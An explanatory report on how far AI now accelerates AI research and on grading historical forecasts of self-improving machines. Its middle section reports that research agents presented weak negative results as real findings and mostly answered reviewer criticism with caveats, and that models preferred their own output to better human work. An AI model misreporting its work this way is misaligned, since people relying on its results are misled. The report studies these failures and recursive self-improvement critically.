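Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared code in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. These figures count lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people.

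The share of code that AI writes does not show how much faster engineers work. Suppose an engineer spends half the week typing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking others' code. A model that did all the typing instantly would only double the engineer's output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

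Checking machine-written code has become the bottleneck. An expert quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) says that Anthropic's developers have to go through the code line by line because the machine too often invents something that does not work. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that its staff correct Claude less often than they used to, and that many of them consider its code about as good as human code. Claude also automatically reviews every proposed change. Anthropic tested these reviews on old changes and found that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

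Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The faster program must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The possible speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison between models and people is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

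In a research project that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents also designed the experiments. Their task was to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weaker model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

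Anthropic says the only meaningful human role in this project was setting the direction. In engineering too, people set the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

An example from OpenAI is closer to building a successor. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. They add that the 81-page document describing the models does not mention this contribution.

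### How far AI has sped up Anthropic's research

The most thorough attempt to measure the combined effect is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

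METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on an index that combines many tests. Scores for Anthropic's models on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when other companies' models were included. METR said the difference might arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do.

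METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the rate of progress has doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio points to the timing, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. The public evidence for some speed-up is fairly good, but outsiders have to take METR's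 word that AI caused most of it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four while computing still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If progress on methods depends on the square root of each, tripling it with the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

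The tenfold figure depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for three-quarters and experiments for one-quarter, about four times the labour would be enough. Cotra points out that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at the faster rate. Good's argument raises the same problem about the ratio between gains. METR's assessment does not settle it, because one doubling shows that AI has produced a gain but not whether the next gain will be larger or smaller.

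Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic researchers spoke of "signs of life" there.

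### Inventing a method and answering an open question

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models can invent a training method without help. The models had to find any method that improved training as much as a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They had never encountered that technique, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The best result was 15 per cent of the human method's gain. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 70, for example, the best model's method would have raised it to 53. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

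This test is directly relevant to learning to learn, because a training method is a learning rule. But it covers only one technique, and a model might have done better at matching another.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more open questions, the central ones from two unpublished research papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and further credit for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results, giving one paper 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

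The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed were close to those the human authors had taken. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and spent less than half of their model credit. Over dozens of rounds of revision, automatic reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

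Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading a machine's work. Another attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the fault was probably not specific to one model.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six newer, stronger models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that top its index of capabilities. In the research tasks the models still tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a machine that would have to judge its own successor.

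These failures are compatible with METR's doubling, because METR measured a company in which people choose the questions and AI does much of the work. Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. tested models that also had to decide what was worth trying and when to give up on it.

### The five levels of "the last AI built by humans"

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions published a five-level scale for such systems in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels. The post office examples are this report's own.

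| Level | What the AI controls | At the post office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed | The sorter runs a retraining plan that the staff wrote |
| 2 | Finding its weak spots and choosing how to fix them | It discovers that it misreads sevens, and picks a remedy |
| 3 | What it learns next | It chooses which letters to practise on |
| 4 | How it adapts after release | It goes on adjusting once it is at work |
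| 5 | The improvement process itself | It rewrites the procedure by which it does all this |

The researchers placed 75.4 per cent (about 370) of 491 existing papers at Levels 1 and 2, 5.9 per cent (29) at Level 5, and the remaining 92 or so at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 5 system can alter its improvement process but does not necessarily keep getting better by doing so, since the researchers treat sustained gains across successive generations of models as an open problem. Lu describes a very similar five-part scheme by Duan and colleagues, which makes this distinction explicit by separating "structural" from "effective" recursion.

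The researchers expect programming to be the clearest route to further self-improvement, because tests give immediate feedback on software changes. Feedback in robotics or medicine is slower and costs more.

The scale ranks systems by what they control, not how fast they improve, so a Level 5 system could improve by only 0.01 per cent a year. Companies' own danger thresholds depend more on speed. One of OpenAI's signs of fully automated research is that a generation's worth of model improvement takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace is sustained. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It says that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning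 threshold, and agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### The decisions that people keep

Even at Level 5, the scale allows people to set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto a release. People currently decide much more than that.

| Step in making a new model | Who does it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the weights | Machines, nearly always by a rule that people chose |
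| Speeding up a program or running an experiment with a fixed goal | Machines, often better than people |
| Writing code | Mostly machines at Anthropic, with people directing and reviewing |
| Proposing the next experiment | People and machines together |
| Inventing a new training method | Mostly people |
| Choosing the problem and deciding which results to trust | People |

Anthropic argues that the last row may matter less than it seems. Most progress in AI comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at this work. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, each researcher could direct far more of this work than before. This is a sound argument for expecting faster progress with people in charge, but a machine that designed its successor alone would also need to choose problems well.

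Anthropic has tried to measure that judgment. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, gave various models the record up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

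## How the verdict on each forecast depends on the meaning chosen

A forecast of self-improving machines may have come true decades ago if its author meant learning from experience, but only in part if the author meant machines that design their successors. Many early texts also make several claims in one sentence, and some can be right while others are wrong.

### Five steps for grading a forecast

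A reader can treat the forecasts alike by taking the same steps with each.

1. Split the text into single claims, each of which could come true without the others.
2. Label each claim as learning from experience, learning to learn or designing a successor. Some claims, such as a forecast about chess, involve none of these.
3. Note any date, probability or condition.
4. Take the test of success from the author's own words.
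5. Give one of seven grades: met early, met on time, met late, partly met, not met, not yet tested, or too vague to grade.

"Met early" is for an undated claim that came true almost at once, and "partly met" is for one that has only partly come true so far. "Not met" means the date has passed and the predicted event still hasn't happened. "Not yet tested" is for a claim whose date is still to come or whose condition has never been true.

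The fourth step often decides the grade. In his 1959 lecture, Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take about 13 to 30 years, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In the 1980s companies used expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook estimate that one of them, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders, was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. A generous grader might count such programs as really useful and mark the forecast correct. But Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near the critical size, which seems to mean the size at which it could design a better one. A program for configuring orders was nowhere near that. Today's language models, which write much of the code for their successors, fit that description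 far better, and they arrived more than thirty years after his range ended.

### The grades

"None" in the second column means that the claim does not involve any of the three kinds of self-improvement.

| Forecast | Meaning | Date | Probability or condition | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: machines help to make up their own programs | Learning, or designing a successor | The near future | None | Narrow reading: met on time. Broad reading: met late |
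| Turing, 1950: interrogators are right at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes | None | About 2000 | None | Met late, by 2025 |
| Turing, about 1951: machines outstrip people | Learning | "Not long" after the start | Once machine thinking has started | Too vague to grade |
| Dartmouth, 1955: a significant advance on at least one problem | Any, or none | One summer | If a well-chosen group works together | Too vague to grade |
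| Dartmouth, 1955, item 5: an intelligent machine improves itself | Not stated | None | "Probably"; if the machine is truly intelligent | As learning: met early. As designing a successor: partly met |
| Good, 1959: people develop a really useful artificial brain | None | By the end of 2058 | "Odds on" | Met on time, if language models count |
| Good, 1959: this takes 13 to 30 years | None | About 1972 to 1989 | If it happens within 100 years | Met late, if language models count |
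| Good, 1959: an explosion follows | Designing a successor | None | If people design a good enough machine | Not yet tested |
| Good, 1965: people build an ultraintelligent machine | None | By the end of 2000 | "More probable than not" | Not met |
| Good, 1965: that machine leads to an intelligence explosion | Designing a successor | None | If people build it | Not yet tested |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | None | November 1967 | Unless the rules bar it | Met late, in 1997 |
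| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work that a man can do | None | 1980 | None | Not met |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence | None | "Within our lifetime" | "May" | Too vague to grade |
| Minsky, 1966: a rapid evolution of programs begins | Designing a successor | None | If people write a program that can really improve itself | Not yet tested |

Every claim in the table about an explosion or a rapid evolution is conditional and undated, and none has been tested. The claims with firm dates are mostly about what machines can do, regardless of who or what improves them. The famous failures of early AI forecasting are therefore weak evidence about whether the early writers were right about self-improvement.

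Minsky's 1961 claim is too vague to judge because "may" allows for either outcome. He died in 2016, before any machine had surpassed people in general intelligence, but that doesn't make his claim false. The table leaves out the three-to-eight-year forecast that *Life* attributed to him, because he denied making it.

The chess forecast is easier to grade. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, about thirty years after the deadline, according to Conversable Economist. Deep Blue never held the official title, so a strict grader could say that it beat the champion without becoming champion. The forecast's exception for rules that bar computers does not excuse the late date, because the best programs of 1968 played well below master level, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that tracks AI predictions.

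Turing's forecast about the imitation game is easier to judge if its claims about performance and storage are separated. He expected computers with about a billion binary digits of storage to reach his standard. Llama 3.1, one of the two models that reached it in 2025, has hundreds of billions of weights, so it would need hundreds of times as much storage even at one binary digit per weight. The performance claim came true late, but nothing so far supports the storage claim.

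### Dartmouth's item 5

Of the three sentences on self-improvement in the Dartmouth proposal, only the first and third are predictions. The second is a claim about 1955, that some schemes for self-improvement already existed and deserved study. The third predicts that people can probably study self-improvement abstractly, which came true within a year, when Ray Solomonoff circulated his paper on a machine that improves its own prediction methods.

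The first sentence predicts that a truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself. If this means learning from experience, machines were already doing it. In the proposal's biographies, McCarthy and colleagues credit Minsky with building a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, and Shannon with work on designing machines that learn. Samuel's checkers program followed within a few years.

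None of these machines was truly intelligent, so strictly speaking they don't test the sentence. They do show that a machine can improve itself by learning without being truly intelligent, which is more than the proposal predicted. But a forecast shows little foresight if a machine in one of the authors' laboratories had already fulfilled it.

If the sentence means designing a successor, it has come true only in part. Machines now write most of the code at one leading company and have shortened the training of later models, but eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) reports that people still drive the development of those models. The forecast has no deadline, so the rest of it could still come true. Somebody who doubts that present models are truly intelligent could say that the forecast has not yet been tested, because the proposal gives no way to tell whether they are.

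### Turing's machine that helps with its own programs

Turing claimed that a machine could be its own subject matter in three ways: it could help write its own programs, predict the effects of changes to itself, and modify its programs based on results. He gave no probability for any of the three.

On a narrow reading, the first claim came true within about five years. According to the same Dartmouth biographies, Rochester had worked out some of the automatic programming techniques "in wide use today", meaning August 1955. With such techniques, a programmer writes in a more convenient notation and the computer translates it into its own instructions. The computer is then helping to make up its own programs, which is all Turing promised in this claim.

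The context supports a broader reading. Turing was answering people who said that a machine could not be the subject of its own thought, and a translating routine isn't about the machine running it. It could equally translate a program for some other computer. A better example is a coding agent that examines records of its own failures and rewrites its code. Researchers demonstrated one in 2025, 75 years after Turing's paper, which is too long for any ordinary meaning of "the near future".

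The verdict on the claim about predicting changes also depends on its meaning. Turing (1950) had explained earlier in the paper that one computer can mimic any other machine of the same general kind, given a table of how that machine behaves and enough speed and storage. If the claim is only that a computer could predict what a changed version of itself would do, it follows almost directly, because the computer could mimic that version step by step. Predicting whether a change will make the machine better at a difficult task is much harder. The self-editing agents of 2025 attempted real programming tasks after each change because nobody had a way to work out their scores beforehand.

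Turing's third claim came true on time if any change a machine makes in response to results counts. Within the decade, Samuel's player was adjusting its play in this way, and by 1958 Friedberg had a machine for evolving programs. If the claim requires a machine to rewrite substantial programs of its own for a purpose, it again came true only in recent years.

### Good's sentence of 1965

Good's main forecast of 1965, a single sentence, is that people will build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000, that an intelligence explosion will follow, and that people will then not need to invent anything more. Only the first of these three claims has a date.

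The claim that gave a date is wrong. Good's definition requires a machine that far surpasses any person in *all* intellectual activities, which excludes Deep Blue and every other program of the twentieth century. It also excludes the public models of 2026, which fell short of ordinary professional standards when Epoch AI tested them on its own research work.

The claims about an explosion and a last invention remain untested, because they concern what happens after somebody builds such a machine.

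Good's forecast of the kind of machine was more accurate. He thought it would probably be a very large neural network, skilled with language and taught partly by reinforcement. He expected people to use it to translate languages and perhaps to produce "fine prose and poetry at high speed". He also thought it very possible that scientific imagination depends more on something like ordinary language than on formal logic. Today's leading models are very large neural networks that learn from text and reinforcement, and they translate and write quickly. His suggestion of connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radios was not adopted, but he had said only that it might work.

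Strictly speaking, these technical claims are also untested, because they describe the *first ultraintelligent* machine and nobody has built one. Someone might still build it by a completely different method. But Good predicted which approach would take machines furthest much better than he predicted the date.

### What a probability adds

Good called his dated claim "more probable than not", so it can be scored as well as graded. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

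Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000, so the outcome is 0 and the score is the square of Good's probability. A forecaster with no opinion would say 50 per cent and score 0.25. Good's score is 0.26 if he meant 51 per cent, 0.36 if he meant 60 per cent, and 0.81 if he meant 90 per cent. His words allow any probability above 50 per cent, so we can conclude only that he did worse than the forecaster with no opinion.

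In 1959 Good had also called it "odds on" that people would develop a really useful artificial brain within 100 years. If present language models count as one, the outcome is 1, and any probability above 0.5 scores below 0.25. If he meant 60 per cent both times, he scores 0.16 for the earlier forecast and 0.36 for the later one, an average of 0.26.

A single miss doesn't show that the probability was wrong. If Good had made a hundred independent forecasts at 60 per cent, and each probability had been correct, about forty of the predicted events would still not have happened. His average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 he would get by always answering 50 per cent.

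The Brier score can so far be applied only to the dated part of Good's forecast, because there is no outcome yet to compare with his "unquestionably" for the explosion. Taking that word to mean 99 per cent, he will score 0.0001 if an ultraintelligent machine leads to an explosion and 0.98 if it doesn't, so he risked a much worse score on this claim than on the date. Few other early forecasters gave probabilities that can be scored. Simon and Newell gave none for their four predictions, and Turing gave none for the imitation game. The 70 per cent in Turing's forecast is the interrogator's chance of being right, not his own confidence in the prediction.

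Later surveys of experts did ask for probabilities. In AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) used Brier scores to check forecasts of particular AI milestones. For comparison, he randomly shuffled the experts' dates among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, worse than answering 50 per cent to every question. He cautiously concluded that the experts had some idea of which areas would progress fastest.

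### How published reviews judged the early forecasts

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, provide many of the tools for this kind of grading. They count any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction, and separate predictions with dates from conditional ones. They advise readers to find the most reasonable version of a prediction that could still turn out false, and to judge what the author wrote at the time instead of later explanations. In a 1998 email headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon likewise sent an enquirer to the whole article for the reasons behind the four predictions, which he said had nothing to do with the Turing test.

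Armstrong and colleagues are sympathetic to the Dartmouth proposal in their case study. They point out that its four authors were as expert as anyone in 1955, had divided the problem sensibly, and had a record of solving difficult problems with simple models. Computers were already doing arithmetic that only highly skilled people had been able to do, so there was little reason to think that understanding English would be much harder. They also point out that the proposal did not discuss its assumption that the brain wasted most of its processing. Anyone who expected machines like the IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design, to become intelligent was assuming this, because the 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory.

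Even so, they conclude that the predictions were "very wrong", because all the tasks proved much harder than the proposal claimed and nobody had completed them by 2014. This seems too harsh. The proposal predicted a significant advance on *one or more* problems, which is much less than completing them all. It also made the advance conditional on a chosen group working together for a summer. Dejan AI's *How did the 1955 plan for AI go?* (2026) reports that McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for two months and was offered $7,500 for five weeks. The meeting lasted about eight weeks, but few people stayed throughout and they did almost no joint work, so the condition was hardly met.

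Armstrong and colleagues also treat self-improvement as one task among several, without distinguishing its kinds. By 2014 programs had been learning from experience for more than fifty years, so their verdict on self-improvement is right only if the term means something more ambitious than that.

Their wider study covers 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, taken from a collection of 257 made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Good's guess of 20 years for a useful brain and Simon's of 20 years for machines that could do any work both fall in that range. Experts' dates were spread about as widely as other people's. These findings are a reason to distrust such dates in general, whichever kind of improvement the forecaster expected.

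In a 2016 study, Muehlhauser examined how well people had predicted machines with roughly human-level intelligence. He tracked down the original texts and found that writers often exaggerate how much early researchers promised, so his study is a useful check on the wording. He records when people expected such a machine, but not whether they thought it would learn its abilities or be designed by earlier machines. He therefore groups Minsky's hope that machines would surpass people within a lifetime with Good's argument about machines designing machines, as evidence of early optimism. The study documents that optimism well but doesn't show whether forecasts of self-improvement did better or worse than other forecasts.

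Later reviews have mostly looked beyond AI. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found it hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises, because many forecasts were too imprecise to judge and very few gave a numerical confidence level. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, took a simpler approach. He had the research group Arb check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had thought hard about the future but were not famous merely for having been right about it, and concluded that their record seemed fine. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found their record quite bad overall, according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. The two reviews judged different people, so they could both be right.

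Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Karnofsky's review marks this forecast as incorrect, but a reader objected, and the dispute involves the same problem as item 5. The forecast was right if "space travel" means that a person goes into space, which happened twelve years later, but wrong if it means that ordinary people can buy a ticket.

Dejan AI's item-by-item review of the Dartmouth proposal is the most recent and the closest to this history's subject. It concludes that self-improvement "stops short of a machine that designs its own successor". That is accurate, but the review considers only the most demanding meaning of item 5 and leaves out learning, which fits the proposers' own research plans better. None of these reviews grades the same forecast separately for learning from experience, learning to learn and designing a successor.

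### Choosing the meaning after the event

The obvious objection to grading each meaning separately is that an admirer could then defend any forecast. As long as machines learn but don't design their successors, the admirer can say that "self-improvement" always meant learning, and if a machine designs its successor next year, the admirer can say that it always meant designing successors.

The author's wording should decide which meaning applies. Calling Deep Blue ultraintelligent does not make Good's date correct, because Good defined the term. Where the wording allows two meanings, as in item 5, the forecast gets both grades, and anyone who reports the success must also report the shortfall.

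A forecast graded under two meanings should not get double credit. A text with three possible meanings has three chances to be right, so one success among them is weak evidence of foresight. Armstrong and colleagues make the related point that restating a vague prediction so that it could fail often shows that it rules out less than it seemed to. The narrow reading of Turing's claim about programs, for example, came true quickly because it rules out so little.

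Critics can misuse the choice of meaning as easily as admirers can. Armstrong and colleagues recall Schopenhauer's mocking advice to win arguments by stretching an opponent's claim as far as possible and keeping one's own narrow. They also suggest imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, had made the prediction, and checking whether the verdict changes. A reader who credits Turing with foreseeing automatic programming can ask whether they would give the same sentence as much credit if it had appeared in Darrach's magazine article.

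This doesn't remove all disagreement, because people can differ over whether a text is ambiguous. The best protection is to settle the meaning before anyone knows the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark as writing that "in the near future" AI systems "could" become able to design, build and train better successors on their own. The meaning is clear, but the date is as vague as Turing's in 1950, and "could", like Minsky's "may", lets the forecaster deny being wrong if it doesn't happen. Anyone who wants to grade the forecast later would do well to agree now on a year and on how much human help "on their own" allows.

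### When the date passes but the condition never came true

The opposite mistake is to mark a conditional claim as false because a date has passed. Boys Who Cried AI lists Good's 1965 sentence as closed and incorrect because the twentieth century ended without a machine that matched general human intelligence. That grade is right for the dated claim. But the site ends the quotation just before the words about the last invention and the explosion, then describes what remains as the foundational statement of the intelligence-explosion idea, so a reader could easily conclude that the idea itself failed in 2000.

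A conditional claim is false only if the condition comes true and the predicted result doesn't follow. Suppose someone predicts that it will rain on Saturday, and that if it rains, the village will cancel its cricket match. If Saturday is dry and the match goes ahead, the first prediction was wrong, but the second remains untested.

Good missed his date because he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, so a reader might reasonably trust his confidence about the explosion less. But his argument for the explosion did not depend on the date. Its weakest step, that each gain makes the next one no harder to get, is equally doubtful whether the machine is built in 1990 or 2050.

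A grade of "not yet tested" doesn't count in a forecast's favor either. Nobody has refuted Good's 1965 claim about the explosion, but only because nobody has built the machine needed to test it. The same is true of Minsky's forecast of rapid evolution, although his condition may be met sooner, because it requires only a program that can understand and improve something as complicated as itself. Agents that edit their own code already do a little of this. If one of them learned to improve its whole design, including its language model, and its gains then shrank to nothing over several rounds, that would count against Minsky's forecast, but Good's would remain untested.
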